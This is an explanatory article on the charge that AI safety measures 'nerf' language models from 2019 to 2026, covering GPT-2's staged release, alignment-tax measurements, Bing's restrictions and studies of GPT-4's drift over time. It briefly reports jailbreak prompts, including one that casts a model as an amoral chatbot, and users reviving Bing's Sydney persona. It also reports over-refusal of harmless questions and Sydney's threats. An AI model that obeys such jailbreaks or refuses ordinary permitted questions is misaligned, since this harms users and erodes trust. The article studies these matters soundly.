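# AI safety and AI capability: the charge that safety measures "nerf" models, from 2019 to 2026

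## What "safety" and "nerfing" mean, and what a safety measure can take away

In June 2026 a user typed "Tell me about mitochondria" into Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and it declined to answer. Sam Schechner reported the user's screenshot in a Wall Street Journal story that Mint carried, among many complaints about blocked questions in biology, chemistry and mathematics.

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Its critics say that the resulting measures make models worse, censor them, or protect established firms from competitors. They usually say that a developer has "nerfed" the model, a video game term for weakening something on purpose. Critics have made this charge against language model developers since 2019, when a developer first withheld a model from the public. Judging the charge in any given case requires knowing which harm the developer wanted to prevent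 and exactly what the user lost, and most complaints include neither.

### Four meanings of "AI safety"

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus among researchers on what makes a topic part of AI safety. In everyday arguments, people use the word "safety" in at least four ways.

The most dramatic meaning of "safety" is preventing catastrophe, defined as mass death or the loss of human control over AI systems. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is an example. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes the bill's main aim as keeping certain models from causing mass casualties or very large financial damage.

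Misuse prevention aims to stop people from using an AI system to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Most of the public has encountered "safety" in the sense of content moderation, as when a chatbot refuses to write a racist joke. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, argued at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain that harms of this kind should be taken as seriously as extinction. She asked whether it was not "existential for her" when a woman's abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs. Wang takes Harris to be asking whose safety the summit was about.

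Engineers often use "safety" to mean reliability. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines AI safety as ensuring that systems work as intended throughout their lifecycle. By this definition, a program is unsafe if it reads X-rays well in one hospital but badly in another that has a different scanner, even if nobody misuses it and its output offends no one.

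These uses overlap and sometimes conflict. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm and puts deliberate misuse under "security". It suggests that "safety" came to cover every risk from AI partly because the possible catastrophes are so grave. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that the definitions used in AI seldom match the one used in defence and other safety-critical fields, where safety means protecting human lives, the environment and critical assets. Wang compares SB 1047 with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination, bias and other unintended harm in normal use. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for different communities to work together under it without agreeing on what it means.

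That looseness helps coalitions form, but it also helps their opponents. Fable 5's block on biology questions was a measure against misuse, but within days, by Schechner's account, the complaints had widened. Some AI experts accused Anthropic of gatekeeping to harm potential competitors. Others said that safety guardrails lead to a kind of nanny state, a complaint about content moderation. Critics already held that the industry's talk of danger was marketing and a way to box out cheaper open-source models. Only the week before, Anthropic had said that the world would benefit from an international mechanism to slow or pause advanced AI development, a proposal about catastrophe. A badly tuned biology filter is good evidence that the filter needs work, but very weak evidence about hate speech rules or an international pause. Because all of these are called "safety", anger at one easily spreads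 to the others.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still keep the broad label. They want the field to include every project that aims to reduce harm from AI, as long as people judge each project on its merits.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, would rather not use the term "AI safety". He objects that listeners take it to mean that a useless but safe machine would count as success, or that nobody should ever run a risk. He prefers "alignment", by which he means getting advanced AI to produce very good outcomes in the long run. He would call a system "safe" if it had at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it was powerful enough to matter, since people can already build harmless AI that achieves little. So even Soares, one of the field's most pessimistic members, regards the lobotomised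 chatbot of the best-known caricature of safety work as a failure. He does favour less work on capabilities and less publication of it, to gain time. That would slow development but leave existing products as they are.

### Where "nerf" comes from

Merriam-Webster defines the verb "nerf" as to reduce the effectiveness of something in a video game, and more broadly as to make anything less useful or effective. It illustrates the broad sense with a writer's complaint that Microsoft nerfed its AI chatbot by limiting the number of messages and toning down its personality.

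The gaming sense probably dates from Ultima Online, a 1997 online role-playing game. Its lead designer, Raph Koster, recalls in *Nerfing* that his team reduced the power of swords and players then complained of hitting each other with "nerf swords", after the foam toys. Merriam-Webster treats this origin as alleged. Koster defends the practice. He accepts that players hate nerfs but thinks they are inevitable, because testing never catches every imbalance. He argues that if designers strengthen every other weapon instead of weakening the overpowered one, the monsters become too weak and the whole game has to be rebalanced.

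The gaming term "nerf" fits AI imperfectly. A player whose sword is weakened can prove that it used to be stronger, but Fable 5 blocked biology from the day of its public release, so ordinary users never had an unblocked version. "Nerf" also implies intent, and a model can get worse, or seem to, without anyone intending it.

### How developers make a model, and where a safeguard can act

Developers first pre-train a language model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. Whenever the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and penalise those the raters dislike. Some examples pair a request,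 such as one for bomb-making instructions, with a refusal, and the model learns from them to refuse similar requests.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Users interact with the system, and a safeguard can be in any part of it or outside it.

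**Training data.** Developers can remove dangerous material before pre-training starts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes keyword filters and automated classifiers that remove documents on weapons or methods of attack. This can also remove knowledge that people need for good ends. Research on pathogens can help people make vaccines as well as weapons, and the Forum warns that removing all such dual-use content would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Filtering also offers incomplete protection, because a model may assemble a dangerous method from harmless sources, and a user can paste missing facts into the prompt.

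Training a model to refuse dangerous requests even when they are cleverly reworded may also make it refuse ordinary medical questions, a problem called over-refusal. Whether safety training makes a model worse at unrelated work is a separate question, which researchers discuss under the name "alignment tax". No untouched original exists for comparison, because the post-training that teaches a model to refuse also teaches it to follow instructions at all.

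A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests, answers or both and flags the risky ones. The system can then block the reply, end the session or call in a human reviewer. In Fable 5, it instead passed the request to a less capable model, an arrangement known as a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says it deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked because good and bad purposes look so alike in that field. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the components of snake venom that crash blood pressure. A classifier strict enough to catch nearly every dangerous request will therefore also stop harmless ones, which are called false positives. Classifiers have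 smaller drawbacks too. They add waiting time and computing cost, and stored logs and human review reduce privacy.

**Limits on who gets access.** Developers can check identities, sort users into tiers, and give vetted groups a version with fewer safeguards. The Forum's example is a verified medical researcher who may discuss a pathogen's characteristics in more detail than the public can. People outside the vetted group get less help from the model, and those inside it give up some privacy and convenience to prove who they are. Developers also restrict what the model can access or do, for instance by cutting its network connection or requiring a person's approval before it runs code, so it finishes fewer tasks on its own.

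**Delaying a release** makes users wait for a model. A company can hold back a finished model or release it in stages, starting with a few testers. Delay can also be the alternative to releasing a model with a cruder safeguard. Anthropic says that waiting for much better biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for users in every other field.

**Law.** Governments can ban a use, impose duties on developers or restrict hardware. Wang cites the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses that pose unacceptable risks, including some facial recognition, and American export controls on advanced chips. A ban takes a service away from everyone in its territory, however good the model is. Chip controls can keep a frontier system out of a country and slow the training of new ones, since pre-training takes enormous computing power. Wang thinks these controls are mostly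 about competition with China and became a safety measure because of the idea of an AI cold war.

Developers usually stack several safeguards so that each covers the gaps in the others, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A disappointing answer may therefore have any of several causes, and users often cannot see which. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, are simpler in this respect because whoever runs them can leave out the classifiers and undo the refusals with a little further training.

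### Ability, willingness, access and pace

A safety measure can reduce four different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Ability, or capability, is what a model can do when it tries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it roughly as a performance ceiling. For example, a nursing student might ask how a virus enters a cell and get a confused answer because the developer had removed virology from the training data. To show such a loss, a tester needs two versions of one model that differ only in the safety measure, and a set of tasks that neither version refuses. A lower score for the safer version then counts as lost ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the common method of comparing a new model with its predecessors, but this cannot isolate the effect of a safety measure, since successive models differ in far more than their safeguards.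 The tester should also try other prompts and a little retraining, because a skill that comes straight back was still in the model.

Willingness is what a model, or the system around it, will do when asked. The term refers only to behaviour, not to an inner life. For example, a chatbot shows a lack of willingness if a parent asks for the safe dose of a common painkiller for a six-year-old and it replies only that they should see a doctor. Evidence of lost willingness comes from counting refusals of requests that reviewers have judged harmless. The evidence is stronger if the same model is also shown to answer when someone rewords the question or switches off the filter.

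A refusal shows that a model is unwilling to answer, but the model may still be able to. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, so the missing answer in the mitochondria case doesn't show what the model could have explained. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answered flagged prompts, and evaluators who wanted to score Fable 5 alone had to search the logs for the weaker model's answers and separate them out.

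Sometimes a user cannot tell the two losses apart. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had disclosed such a case in the system card for Fable 5, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI models and would not tell users when this happened. An engineer who received poor help could reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the job. Only a comparison with the same model without the restriction would have shown otherwise. A day later, Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised and would make the safeguard visible.

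Access means who may use a model, or which version of it. For example, a hospital laboratory might get a version that discusses pathogens freely, while a retired doctor at home does not. The main evidence is eligibility rules, contracts, and the developer's account of how its versions differ. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both products used the same underlying model, so the public lacked only permission to use it with those safeguards lifted.

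Pace is how fast the frontier advances, where the frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given date. If a safety measure slows the pace, a translation app that could have handled a grandmother's dialect this spring handles it next spring instead. Evidence of lost pace is the hardest to collect, because it requires an estimate of what developers would have built without the measure. A postponed launch is not enough evidence, because a company that trains a model and keeps it in-house has already moved the frontier, and the public has only lost access for a while. The frontier slows only if developers train their next models later, or train less, and no rival makes up the difference.

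## 2019 to 2022: the first withheld model and the idea of an alignment tax

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced a language model, GPT-2, and said it would not release it. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening line for a page or more in a matching style. On familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, it produced reasonable text about half the time. It also made errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

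### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the weights of its full GPT-2 model, along with the training data and code. Researchers received a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller model, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model but hoped that few would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the consequences.

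Withholding the full GPT-2 restricted who could use it but did not make it less capable. Only OpenAI's staff and, from May, some chosen partners had access. OpenAI also wrote that nobody can control research this basic without slowing AI as a whole. There is little sign that withholding GPT-2 slowed AI research. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion.

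Many language researchers thought the danger was a pretext. A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics mostly thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt. Others found it ironic that a nonprofit named OpenAI was closing off its work. VentureBeat also noted that other researchers could not fully verify results from a model they did not have.

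The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for release by comparing GPT-2 with Photoshop. It said that people worried about abuse when Photoshop appeared, yet 30 years later society was relatively unscathed because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. By this argument, wide release protects the public by teaching people to be suspicious. The comparison is weaker on scale, because a person had to make each doctored photograph, whereas OpenAI was worried about a program that could produce thousands of texts.

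In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the time between releases was meant for studying risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, OpenAI's partners at several universities tested the larger models.

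Researchers at Cornell found that people were nearly as ready to believe GPT-2's news articles as real ones. In one group, 72% judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles, although a person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from different sizes of GPT-2 out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and other ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for a detector to be used alone.

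By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. This could mean that the model was harmless, or that too few people had been able to use it for misuse to appear. The 774-million-parameter version slightly supports the critics, since the public had been able to use it for months and readers found it almost as convincing as the full model. The decision did at least start an argument about when researchers should publish. A contributor to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the most attention-grabbing AI governance discussion of 2019.

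### The idea of an alignment tax

Withholding GPT-2 did not make the model worse. By 2019, however, some researchers had begun to discuss whether making an AI system safe would make it slower to build or less capable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that an aligned advanced AI takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and because its makers cannot do everything the fastest way. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and the other cuts every possible corner. His proposition was that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever was less.

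The computer scientist Paul Christiano used the phrase "alignment tax" in a talk in San Francisco in August 2019, and credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists this talk as the first attested use. Christiano used the phrase for the competence a person might have to give up to get an AI that robustly tries to do what they want.

*Alignment Tax*, by markovial and Dakara on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, defines the term as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance that can come with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If the tax is total, an aligned system does nothing useful, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none. Markovial and Dakara expect the real tax to be somewhere in between.

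The size of the tax matters because developers compete. Suppose two companies have the same chips and ideas, and one spends an extra six months making its model safe. The other launches first, wins the customers, and uses the revenue to train its next model. The careful company then has to catch up while still paying for safety. If its investors lose patience, it drops the extra safety work or goes out of business, and either way the models people use come from developers who skipped it. A careful company can survive this only if its lead is longer than the delay that safety adds, or if its rivals have to face the same burden.

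Markovial and Dakara attribute to Christiano two ways to deal with the alignment tax. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it and hold a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can reduce it until developers will accept it anyway. People who worry about catastrophe therefore also have a reason to dislike safety measures that make a model worse, because users will leave for a model without them.

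The argument holds only if buyers want whatever the unaligned model does better. If they prefer the aligned model, competition favours alignment. OpenAI tested this assumption in 2022 on requests from its own customers.

### A formula, with a worked example

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a difference between two test scores:

Δ(tax) = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

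Here θ_pre is the model's weights before safety training, θ_safe is its weights afterwards, and Φ is the score on a suite of general tests. The result is positive if safety training lowered the score and negative if it raised it.

Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, further safety training with 10,000 examples. They trained it first to imitate good answers and then to prefer the better of two answers. Before and after this training, they ran six general tests scored out of 100.

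| Test | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.90 | 0.28 | 1.62 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.90 | 26.94 | −4.04 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 71.07 | 69.00 | 2.07 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 67.28 | 43.25 | 24.03 |
| HHH (choosing the more helpful, honest and harmless answer) | 86.61 | 84.53 | 2.08 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 46.30 | 34.51 | 11.79 |
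| Average | 49.34 | 43.08 | 6.26 |

The average tax is about 6.3 points, and almost two-thirds of it comes from one test, IFEval. The model's exam knowledge hardly changed and its science score rose, but it became much worse at following users' instructions, which IFEval measures. In return, its score on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, rose from 56.59 to 99.87. But its score on another safety test, which measures stereotyping, fell from 89.85 to 72.61.

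The formula does not distinguish a model that refuses a question from one that does not know the answer, because both usually score zero. Some of a measured alignment tax may therefore consist of refusals.

### Early experiments

Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, ran one of the first experiments on the alignment tax. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Instead of using safety training, they placed this text before each request so that the model would continue in the same manner. They then compared scores with and without the text for models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

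On two tests of Python programming, the small models did significantly worse when the conversations were included in their prompts, which Askell and colleagues thought was because the text confused them. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with the conversations included. On Lambada, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the text slightly lowered the scores of models of every size, though a change in how the testers formatted the question had a much larger effect. For large models, then, this kind of alignment did little harm to performance and sometimes improved it.

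The design isolates the effect of the prompt by comparing the same weights with and without it. But a prompt is one of the mildest safety measures, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still reduce capability.

OpenAI found an alignment tax the following year when it made InstructGPT from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the system answered 31,000 requests from customers, and an algorithm adjusted its weights so that its answers would score higher with the reward model. This last step is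 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

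But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending to a passage, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They applied the argument from competition to their own company's product, worrying that the tax would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models, and wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

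During the reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates that trained the model to predict text from its original training data. This reduced the drops in score on all the tests, and on HellaSwag the model overtook GPT-3. It still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. The contractors liked this model as much as the one trained without the added updates. The researchers also tried a simpler method, which penalised the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, but this lowered its scores from the reward model and never fully restored those on DROP and SQuAD.

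The alignment tax in computing power was small. Training the largest InstructGPT model with human feedback took 60 petaflop/s-days, a measure of total computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

OpenAI let InstructGPT comply when a user asked for something harmful, and left training it to refuse for later work. When asked outright for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote more of it than GPT-3 did. Its reading and translation scores therefore fell mainly because it was learning to follow instructions in the way that contractors liked, which people overlook when they cite it as proof that censorship makes models stupid. A related side effect has more to do with caution. When a tester asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected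 that the model had learned to hedge because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

Anthropic then trained models directly for harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected people's preferences for helpful and for harmless answers and updated their models with new ratings about once a week. The training improved performance on almost all their language tests, and they could combine it with specialised training in Python or summarising without making either less effective. The effect again depended on model size, with small models doing worse on the tests after training and large ones doing better. Together with the results of Askell and colleagues, this suggested that the tax might shrink as models grew, although both teams worked at Anthropic and tested the same kind of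 model.

The two aims of the training, helpfulness and harmlessness, sometimes conflicted, since a model can be perfectly harmless by declining to help with anything. Askell and colleagues had already written that the best behaviour would be a compromise, because some users ask for help with harming others. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models trained by the usual RLHF methods tended to become harmless at the expense of helpfulness, and called this the evasion problem. A model can become less willing to help while its scores on knowledge and programming tests go up.

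In 2023 Yong Lin and colleagues studied a way to reduce the tax of RLHF with less computation. They averaged the model's weights from before and after the training, hoping to keep the old skills and most of the new behaviour. Sun and colleagues later tried averaging on the Llama model in the table above. By the same formula, the average tax fell from 6.3 points to 1.1, but averaging also undid part of the safety training, lowering the score for refusing harmful requests from 99.87 to 83.29.

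Sun and colleagues used a more selective method. Each step of safety training shifts the model's weights in some direction, and part of that shift may disturb skills the model already has. They used a small set of ordinary examples to estimate which directions mattered for general skills, then removed the part of each step that lay along those directions. This left a tax of 1.4 points and a StrongREJECT score of 94.48. At least in these small models, much of the tax came from how the developers trained for safety, and they could avoid that part, though training took longer.

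The experiments of 2021 and 2022 tested models that developers have since replaced. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers later measurements in a section on the "safety tax". Some of these were made on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

### What counts as "before"

Every figure for the alignment tax depends on which model is the starting point. Sun and colleagues' formula starts from a pre-trained model, but their experiments start from Instruct models, which Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba had already turned into assistants. The 6.3-point loss therefore comes from one more round of safety training and excludes any losses or gains from the earlier rounds.

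A raw pre-trained model is hard to use, even though nobody has trained it to refuse anything. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 answered with more requests for stories, because on the web one writing exercise often follows another. Askell and colleagues excluded models without a prompt from their human comparisons, because such models were very unlikely to keep to the form of a conversation. GPT-3 did better when testers put a few worked examples before the request, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

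Compared with the raw model, the same post-training is a tax on some tests and a large benefit on others. InstructGPT scored lower on reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD, but customers seldom asked OpenAI's models for that kind of work. Of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type, 2.6% were questions about a supplied text, while 45.6% were requests to write something new. A company that used a model only to extract answers from documents could fairly have said that InstructGPT was worse, but most other customers got a far more useful product.

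The contractors' preferences are not a neutral measure either, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to match them, and the contractors followed instructions that OpenAI had written. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this bias with a second group of contractors who had produced none of the training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But both groups rated answers for OpenAI, and people who wanted a model to write something offensive might have judged differently.

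Users who say that a model has been nerfed are usually comparing it with an imagined version of the same assistant that follows instructions equally well but never refuses, rather than with either starting point. The InstructGPT results can't be used to measure how much capability such an assistant would lose through refusal training, because OpenAI had not yet trained the model to refuse.

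## From 2023: the claim that released models were made dumber

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and ten days later restricted it so tightly that users said the company had "lobotomised" it. Unlike critics of GPT-2's staged release, who had complained about a model they could not have, Bing's users complained that a product they already had was now stupider. Users soon made the same complaint about GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing's chatbot, and later about Anthropic's Claude.

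### Bing's chatbot

In long conversations, Bing's chatbot sometimes took on a persona called Sydney, after an internal code name. It produced threats against people who had published its hidden instructions, and declarations of love for a New York Times reporter. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and its reply. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice to early testers, Microsoft said it set the limits because very long conversations could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that the chatbot would also no longer discuss itself.

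Users were angry. Tangermann, in *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI*, quoted a New Scientist editor who found the chatbot restricted "to the point of being useless". Others said its answers had become very short even when they asked for detail, and a programmer complained that the limits made it hard to work through a complex coding problem. Tangermann found that the chatbot declined to continue after almost any request beyond simple fact-checking.

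The limit on turns reduced access to the model, since a programmer who needed twelve exchanges to find a bug had to start again after the fifth, however good the model was. The ban on the chatbot discussing itself reduced its willingness to answer. Neither change shows that the model had lost any ability, and some users soon brought Sydney back with specially written prompts, which suggests that the persona was still in the model. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported that Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day less than a week after imposing them, and Microsoft later allowed 30 turns. The word "lobotomy" stuck even though it fit poorly, because a lobotomy is permanent.

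### The unicorn and the exams

Sébastien Bubeck, who was better informed, soon seemed to confirm that safety training damages a model. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, described experiments at Microsoft Research on an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. In one, the researchers asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing pictures in code. The drawings became more elaborate over about a month as OpenAI continued training the model. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, Bubeck added that the unicorns got worse once OpenAI began to train the model for more safety.

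Bubeck was one of the few people outside OpenAI who could compare successive versions of GPT-4 before its release, and he used the same prompt each time. A bad unicorn drawing points to lost ability, or at least to ability that the usual prompt no longer brought out. It is not a disguised refusal, because nobody trains a model to refuse to draw unicorns.

But a model draws a different unicorn each time it tries, and Bubeck did not say how many drawings he had collected from each version or how he had scored them. Outsiders cannot repeat the test, because OpenAI never released the earlier versions. The timing also does not isolate the cause, since refusal training is usually mixed with the rest of post-training. People often cite the unicorn as proof that GPT-4 got worse after its release, but the decline Bubeck described happened before the public had the model.

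OpenAI made a broader comparison when it released GPT-4 that month. It tested the model before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people, such as the SAT and the LSAT. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. By this measure, post-training didn't make GPT-4 less capable overall, though scores could have fallen on some exams and risen on others, and multiple-choice exams don't test drawing. Both findings could be true if the model kept its knowledge of chemistry and law but got worse at writing code that draws pictures.

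OpenAI did find one clear loss of ability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and before post-training GPT-4's probabilities were accurate. When it gave an answer 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. After post-training, the probabilities matched its real success rate much less well. A hospital that wanted a doctor to check every answer below 90% could have relied on the raw model's probabilities but not on the released model's. OpenAI measured the effect of post-training as a whole, so its figures don't show how much of the loss was due to safety. Most people who used ChatGPT never saw these probabilities and would not have noticed the change.

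### Testing GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By early summer many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. In a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, one user wrote that it had once solved complex coding problems with ease but now struggled to change two lines in a ten-line block. He accused OpenAI of having lobotomised it, and seemed to blame the difficulty of serving so many customers, not safety. In June, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick replied to such reports that he had noticed no decline, though The Decoder's *OpenAI comments on reports of GPT-4 performance loss* also quoted him as describing the GPT-4 in ChatGPT as "always changing".

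OpenAI also sold access to snapshots, which were dated versions of its models that it did not change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 answered the same questions, with the models' randomness set low. The table gives most of the GPT-4 results from the revised version of the paper.

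| Task | What they counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime (1,000 questions) | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a range (500) | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion poll questions (1,506) | Direct answers | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code that passed the tests unedited | 52.0% | 10.0% |
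| Questions that need several facts from Wikipedia | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-4 also improved by about two percentage points on visual puzzles. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4. Its score on the prime number test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of making models worse.

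Only the sensitive questions bear directly on safety. Chen and colleagues chose questions that a model is not supposed to answer, and thought OpenAI had probably added stronger safeguards in June. They also put the same questions inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. The June version answered 31% of these directly, down from 78% for the March version. It also explained its refusals less, giving a one-line apology instead of a paragraph of reasons. All these changes are losses of willingness, mostly of the kind OpenAI wanted. The change on poll questions is more debatable. When asked about the future importance of the United States in the world, the March version picked an answer, while the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions.

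The drop in the programming score was mostly due to formatting. The June version enclosed its code in lines of marks that chat programs use to display code neatly. The researchers sent each answer straight to an automatic judge, which rejected the marks as errors. When they removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version 52%, so GPT-4 had become better at programming while its score fell by four-fifths. The rise on the Wikipedia questions is suspect for the same reason, because the March version sometimes found the right answer but did not write it in the format the software required.

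In both mathematics tests, on prime numbers and happy numbers, Chen and colleagues told the models to think step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. On happy numbers, the March version showed its working in answers of about 2,160 characters, while the June version ignored the instruction and gave only a final answer, in about ten characters. Without the instruction, the June version scored 32.0% on happy numbers, against 27.0% for the March version, and its deficit on primes shrank from 33 percentage points to about nine. Most of the fall in accuracy therefore came from the June version's failure to show its working when asked.

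### The reply from Princeton

The paper first appeared in July 2023 with fewer tasks and a more dramatic result. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 had correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that the model had been made dumber, as they had suspected.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the original test was prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. They gave the same snapshots 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. In their view, both versions were guessing, and only the guess had changed.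 The March version gave longer answers, but these often skipped the actual calculation. For 19,997, it listed every number it needed to divide by, then called the number prime without doing the divisions.

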